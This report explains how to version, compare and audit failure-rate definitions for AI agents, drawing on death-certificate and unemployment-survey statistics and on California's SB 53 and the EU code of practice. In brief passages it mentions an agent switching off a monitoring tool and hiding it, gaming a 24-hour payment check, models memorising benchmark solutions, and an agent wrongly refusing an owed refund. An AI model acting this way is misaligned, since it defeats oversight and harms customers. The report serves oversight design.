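A check can also leave a decision unchanged because it addresses a different question. Social Security's auditors confirmed that the agency had calculated its average wait correctly, and the agency kept using that average.

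These cases are weaker evidence about decisions than about numbers, because nobody knows what the same organisations would have done without the checks. The thresholds and recommendations come from measurement theory and expert judgement, which are good reasons to try them but don't show how much harm they prevent. A company with many similar teams could test this by giving half of them audited failure rates and the other half the usual dashboard, then comparing how much money each group lost to agents' mistakes and what the audits cost.

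## Keeping definitions stable and understood by decision-makers

A metric that passes a known-answer test and an audit can still mislead if someone later changes its definition or if readers misunderstand what it counts. Government statisticians have dealt with both problems for decades, and most of their methods would work for agent metrics.

### A version number beside the figure

If the refund company stops counting escalations and its failure rate drops from 28% to 22%, it could report the change like this:

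| | March | April, old rule | April, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Version 1, from 1 January | Version 1 | Version 2, from 1 April |
| What counts as failure | Crashed, escalated or wrong | Crashed, escalated or wrong | Crashed or wrong |
| Failures | 280 | 280 | 220 |
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 28% | 28% | 22% |

The version numbers show which figures are comparable, and the middle column shows that the agent hasn't changed. The counts show which part of the fraction moved. For example, when Intercom narrowed the denominator of Fin's resolution rate, "250 of 750" became "250 of 500", so readers can see that Fin resolved no more conversations than before.

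Renaming a metric when its definition changes, as DORA did with its recovery metric, helps readers notice the change. But they can learn how much of a shift in the figures comes from the new definition only if someone reports figures under both definitions for a while. California's switch from disengagements to system failures has no such overlap unless companies choose to publish both figures.

The version number should also change when the detector does, for instance when the company gives its AI judge a new prompt.

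### How health statisticians handle a new rule

Countries classify causes of death using the International Classification of Diseases, which the World Health Organization revises every 10 to 20 years. Each revision breaks the continuity of the statistics. When the United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999, one change greatly reduced the number of deaths attributed to pneumonia. A death certificate often lists several conditions, and coders follow rules to pick the underlying cause. The tenth revision treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more illnesses, so coders more often pick one of those illnesses instead.

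Anderson, Miniño and colleagues measured such effects in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (2001). They took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996 that already had a cause assigned under the old rules and classified them again under the new ones. For each cause, they divided the new count by the old count to get a comparability ratio. Septicemia (blood poisoning) accounted for 17,791 of these deaths under the old rules and 21,258 under the new ones, a ratio of 1.19.

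CDC's *Comparability ratio* lists final ratios for major causes of death that range from 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia to 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease. To compare 1998 with 1999, an analyst multiplies the 1998 rate by the ratio. Suppose the recorded death rate from influenza and pneumonia had fallen from 100 per million in 1998 to 72 in 1999. The adjusted 1998 rate would be about 70, so the apparent 28% fall would really be a small rise.

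The study also shows why readers need counts as well as percentages. The new rules cut deaths attributed to viral hepatitis by 16.5% (223 deaths) and those attributed to heart disease by only about 1.5% (8,841 deaths).

A comparability ratio measures only the net effect of a new rule. A ratio of 1 can mean that the rule changed nothing, or that as many deaths moved into the category as out of it. CDC also warns that the ratios may not suit particular age, race or sex groups. Likewise, a ratio that a company calculates from all its refunds may not suit the largest ones.

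### When a parallel survey gave the wrong answer

Statisticians could classify the same deaths twice because the certificates already existed. A new questionnaire is harder to compare with an old one because it can change the answers people give. The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau tested a new questionnaire on a separate sample of 12,000 households before introducing it in January 1994. The results suggested that the new questions would raise the measured unemployment rate by 0.5 percentage points.

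Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, explain why that prediction was wrong. After the main survey switched to the new questions, the separate sample switched to the old ones. If the questions had caused the gap, the separate sample should then have shown lower unemployment than the main survey, but it still showed higher unemployment. Polivka and Miller estimated that the new questions had added only 0.08 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and that something else about how the separate sample was surveyed had added 0.41. One possible reason is that its interviewers had fewer households to cover, so they had more time to pursue people who hadn't responded. The bureau's original article, BLS (1994), now carries a note that some of its estimates were inaccurate.

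The stable total also hid changes in its parts. The new questions raised the measured unemployment rate of men aged 65 and over by 69%, and the share of unemployed people classed as returning to the job market by about 8 percentage points.

A company that changes only how it classifies logged events can avoid the parallel survey's problem by scoring the same log under both the old and new rules, which also takes less data. If the refund company scores the same 1,000 requests under both rules, it can estimate the effect of dropping escalations as 6 points, give or take about 1.5. If it scores 1,000 requests under the old rule and a different 1,000 under the new one, the margin is about 3.8 points, and it would need six or seven times as many requests to get the same precision.

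Some changes, such as a new complaint form that more customers fill in, affect the events being counted. In that case the company should randomly assign customers to the old and new forms and have the same staff handle both groups.

### Thresholds that belong to one version

Suppose company policy is to suspend the agent if its failure rate exceeds 25%. The April rate is 28% under version 1 of the definition and 22% under version 2, so the agent should be suspended only under version 1. If the policy doesn't specify a definition, whoever chooses one also decides whether the agent keeps running.

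The policy should therefore name the version, and someone with authority over the policy should set a new threshold before version 1 ends. Multiplying 25% by 22/28 gives a rough equivalent of 20% under version 2, which April's figure still exceeds. That conversion assumes escalations remain the same share of failures, which would no longer be true if an update made the agent guess instead of escalating. It is safer to ask again how many wrong refunds the company can tolerate.

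### Five events for a comprehension check

Publishing a definition doesn't mean that anyone has understood it. An overseer's understanding can be tested with a few borderline events. Suppose the refund company's report gives this definition:

*Failure rate, version 2: the share of all refund requests in which the agent crashed, or reported the request as complete when the payment record 24 hours later did not match the refund policy.*

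Each decision-maker reads the definition as it appears in the report, then says whether each of these events counts as a failure.

| Event | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent passes a simple request to staff, although it had the authority to settle it. | No | Version 2 doesn't count escalations as failures. |
| 2. The agent pays the wrong amount, then corrects it an hour later. | No | The payment record is right after 24 hours. |
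| 3. The agent refuses a refund that the customer was owed and closes the request. The customer thanks it and leaves. | Yes | The policy required a payment, and the record shows none. |
| 4. The agent pays the right amount but shows the customer another person's address. | No | The rule covers only crashes and payments. |
| 5. The agent crashes, and an employee completes the refund correctly ten minutes later. | Yes | Every crash counts. |

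Someone who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The pattern of mistakes is more useful than the score, especially on a board of eight people. If most members think event 4 counts as a failure, they may take a low failure rate as evidence that the agent protects customers' privacy. The company could then rename the metric "payment failure rate" and report privacy breaches separately.

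Asking whether each event *should* count is also useful. A director who knows that event 1 doesn't count but thinks it should understands the metric and disagrees with it, so more explanation won't help.

### What similar tests have found

Researchers have tested similar checks in other fields. One example is the Current Population Survey, which counts people as employed if they did even an hour of paid work in a given week. It also counts some unpaid work in a family business. In 1988, interviewers described borderline cases to people who had just taken the survey and asked whether each one was work. Martin and Polivka report in *Diagnostics for Redesigning Survey Questionnaires* that only 8% classified all five work cases as the official definition does. The most common mistake was to count too much as work, and the next most common was to exclude every marginal case.

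Rewording the question didn't fix this. In a 1991 experiment, people asked about work "for pay" classified 69% of cases correctly, compared with 67% for the old version. Fewer people wrongly counted volunteering, but more people wrongly excluded unpaid work in a family business. A company that rewrites a confusing definition should repeat the check, because the new wording may only have replaced one misunderstanding with another.

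Training helps more, but some misunderstandings remain. *The Role of Respondent Comprehension and Interviewer Knowledge* (Campanelli, Rothgeb and Martin, 2005) compared about 2,300 members of the public with 1,479 of the survey's interviewers. Almost all the interviewers knew that volunteering doesn't count as work, while 38% of the public got this wrong. But 34% of the interviewers misclassified someone setting up a business, and over a third counted reading job advertisements as looking for work, which their manual explicitly rules out. They had to answer without the manual, so they may do better on the job.

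The closest thing to a test of whether overseers understand failure metrics comes from hospitals. In *A comprehension scale for central-line associated bloodstream infection*, Govindan, Prenovost and colleagues (2018) asked clinicians 11 questions about a report on infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. The report included each hospital's standardised infection ratio, its actual infections divided by the number projected from national data.

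On average, the clinicians answered 61% of the questions correctly. While 95% knew whether a higher or lower ratio was better, only 51% could identify the hospital that was most effective at preventing infections. Just 17% correctly said what would happen to a hospital's projected infections if it started using a tube that halved its actual infections. Knowing which direction is better is therefore weak evidence that someone can use a metric to make decisions.

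The 97 clinicians were volunteers recruited through two researchers' Twitter accounts, so these percentages may not apply to clinicians in general. None of these studies involved people who oversee AI agents. Govindan and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether clinicians who understand infection data act on it differently. The evidence that readers misunderstand metrics is much stronger than the evidence that a comprehension check would improve their decisions. Still, the check takes about ten minutes, so it would be easy to try.

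### Auditing what a number means

Social Security's auditors checked the agency's arithmetic, but not whether its average was a good measure of waiting. An audit of meaning could work like this:

1. The overseer writes down the decision that the metric will inform.
2. The auditor draws a random sample of real events, including ones that the metric doesn't count.
3. People affected by the decision say which events should count, without seeing how the metric treated them.
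4. The staff who apply the rule classify the same events independently.

If the answers in step 3 differ from the rule, the definition doesn't suit the decision. If the staff in step 4 disagree with one another, they aren't all applying the same definition, whatever the published one is.

Even specialist staff often disagree about how to classify a case. Russo, Barnett and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in identifying healthcare associated infections using clinical vignettes*, gave Australian infection prevention nurses up to seven cases and asked them to apply their usual rules. All of them got the easy case right, but only 53% to 75% did so on each of the other six. The lowest score, 53%, was for a type of bloodstream infection that has a national definition and that hospitals must report publicly.

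In one case, a patient had one heart operation with three incisions, two of which became infected. Most nurses correctly counted two infections from one procedure, but some counted one infection from one procedure, and others two infections from three procedures. The infection rate for this one patient would therefore be 200%, 100% or 67%, depending on who filled in the form. Only 23 nurses answered this question, so the share who gave each answer is imprecise.

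Some infection specialists already take such tests every year. Holmes, Moinuddin and Steinfeld (2024), in *Ensuring Accuracy*, describe a mandatory training programme that gives each participant about 30 case studies, including 20 drawn at random from a bank of 42 validated ones. A company could build a similar bank from its agent's disputed cases and use it to test both its staff and the AI judge. *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance* tested GPT-5.1 on 70 invented cases using the official definitions, then analysed the model's explanations for its errors.

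### What California and the EU require

Two sets of rules now make developers of the most capable AI models disclose how they assess severe risks. California's SB 53 is a law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* reproduces in full. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

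| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds for dangerous capabilities? | The developer | The developer, in advance and in measurable terms |
| Who defines a reportable incident? | The law | The AI Act |
| How soon must the developer report an incident? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
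| What happens when the developer changes its safety framework? | It publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | It records the change in a changelog |
| What does the public see? | The framework and summaries of risk assessments, with some redactions | Summaries of the framework and of reports on each model |

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both leave the thresholds to the developer. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that it helps to make companies set their risk tiers beforehand, because they then can't wait until a model is ready to launch to decide what is acceptable. A company can still revise its tiers, so the record of changes matters. METR's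 (2025) sample framework, which is based on the code, includes a changelog section.

SB 53's 30-day rule comes close to requiring versioned definitions, but it requires nothing like parallel reporting. A developer that raises a threshold must explain why. It doesn't have to say which of its existing models would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

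SB 53 is stricter about incidents. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. (The earlier draft set the level at more than 100 deaths, so a reader with an old summary has the wrong definition.)

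Developers still have to interpret the fourth category. If an agent switches off a monitoring tool during ordinary work and hides having done so, the developer first judges whether the risk increased enough to report. A developer that reports must give the state its reasons, but those reports are exempt from California's public records law.

From January 2027, the state will publish anonymised incident totals each year. A rise from two incidents to five could mean that models have become more dangerous, that developers have got better at detecting incidents, or that they now interpret "loss of control", which the law doesn't define, more broadly. The EU code does more to ensure that companies detect incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign it must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders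 a way to report them.

These rules cover severe risks from a small number of developers. They don't require the vendor of a refund agent to define a failed refund, so a buyer who wants a versioned definition, advance notice of changes and an overlap period has to put them in the contract.

### Cost, frozen definitions and gaming

Parallel reporting can be expensive. In the study of death certificates, software rejected about 20% of the 2.3 million records, which left more than 450,000 for people to code by hand. Cost can also delay better definitions. Polivka and Miller report that changes recommended in the 1970s for the employment survey had to wait because there was no money for a large overlap sample.

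Most agent metrics take much less work to compare, because a computer can apply two rules to the same log in minutes. Human review is most of the work, and a company can limit it to cases where the two rules disagree, which in the refund example is 60 requests out of 1,000. The employment survey needed large samples because its designers wanted to detect changes of 0.1 percentage points, but few decisions about agents depend on differences that small.

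A stronger objection is that stable definitions become outdated. The employment survey kept its 1967 wording until 1994. By then, most people used "layoff" to mean losing a job for good, while the survey still used it for workers who expected to be called back. A definition written for an agent that only answers questions could become outdated in the same way once the agent can issue refunds.

Versioning is meant to make changes safe, so it shouldn't discourage them. Reviewing the definition of failure on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, would help. SB 53 requires a yearly review of who counts as a frontier developer and what counts as a frontier model, but not of what counts as a critical safety incident. When the definition changes, reporting failure rates under both the old and new versions for a few months is usually enough. If this overlap had no end date, the company would have two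 official failure rates, and people could quote whichever one they preferred.

Publishing a rule can also make it easier to game. Anyone who knows that version 2 checks payments after 24 hours could let an agent make careless payments and correct them the next morning. But the vendor that built the agent usually knows the rule already, so keeping it secret mostly hides it from buyers and the public.

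A company can publish the definition and keep the test cases private. Models were able to memorise SWE-bench solutions because the tasks were published as well as the rules. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact details for reasons such as security or trade secrets, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. For the 24-hour rule, the company could also check a random sample of payments at unannounced times.
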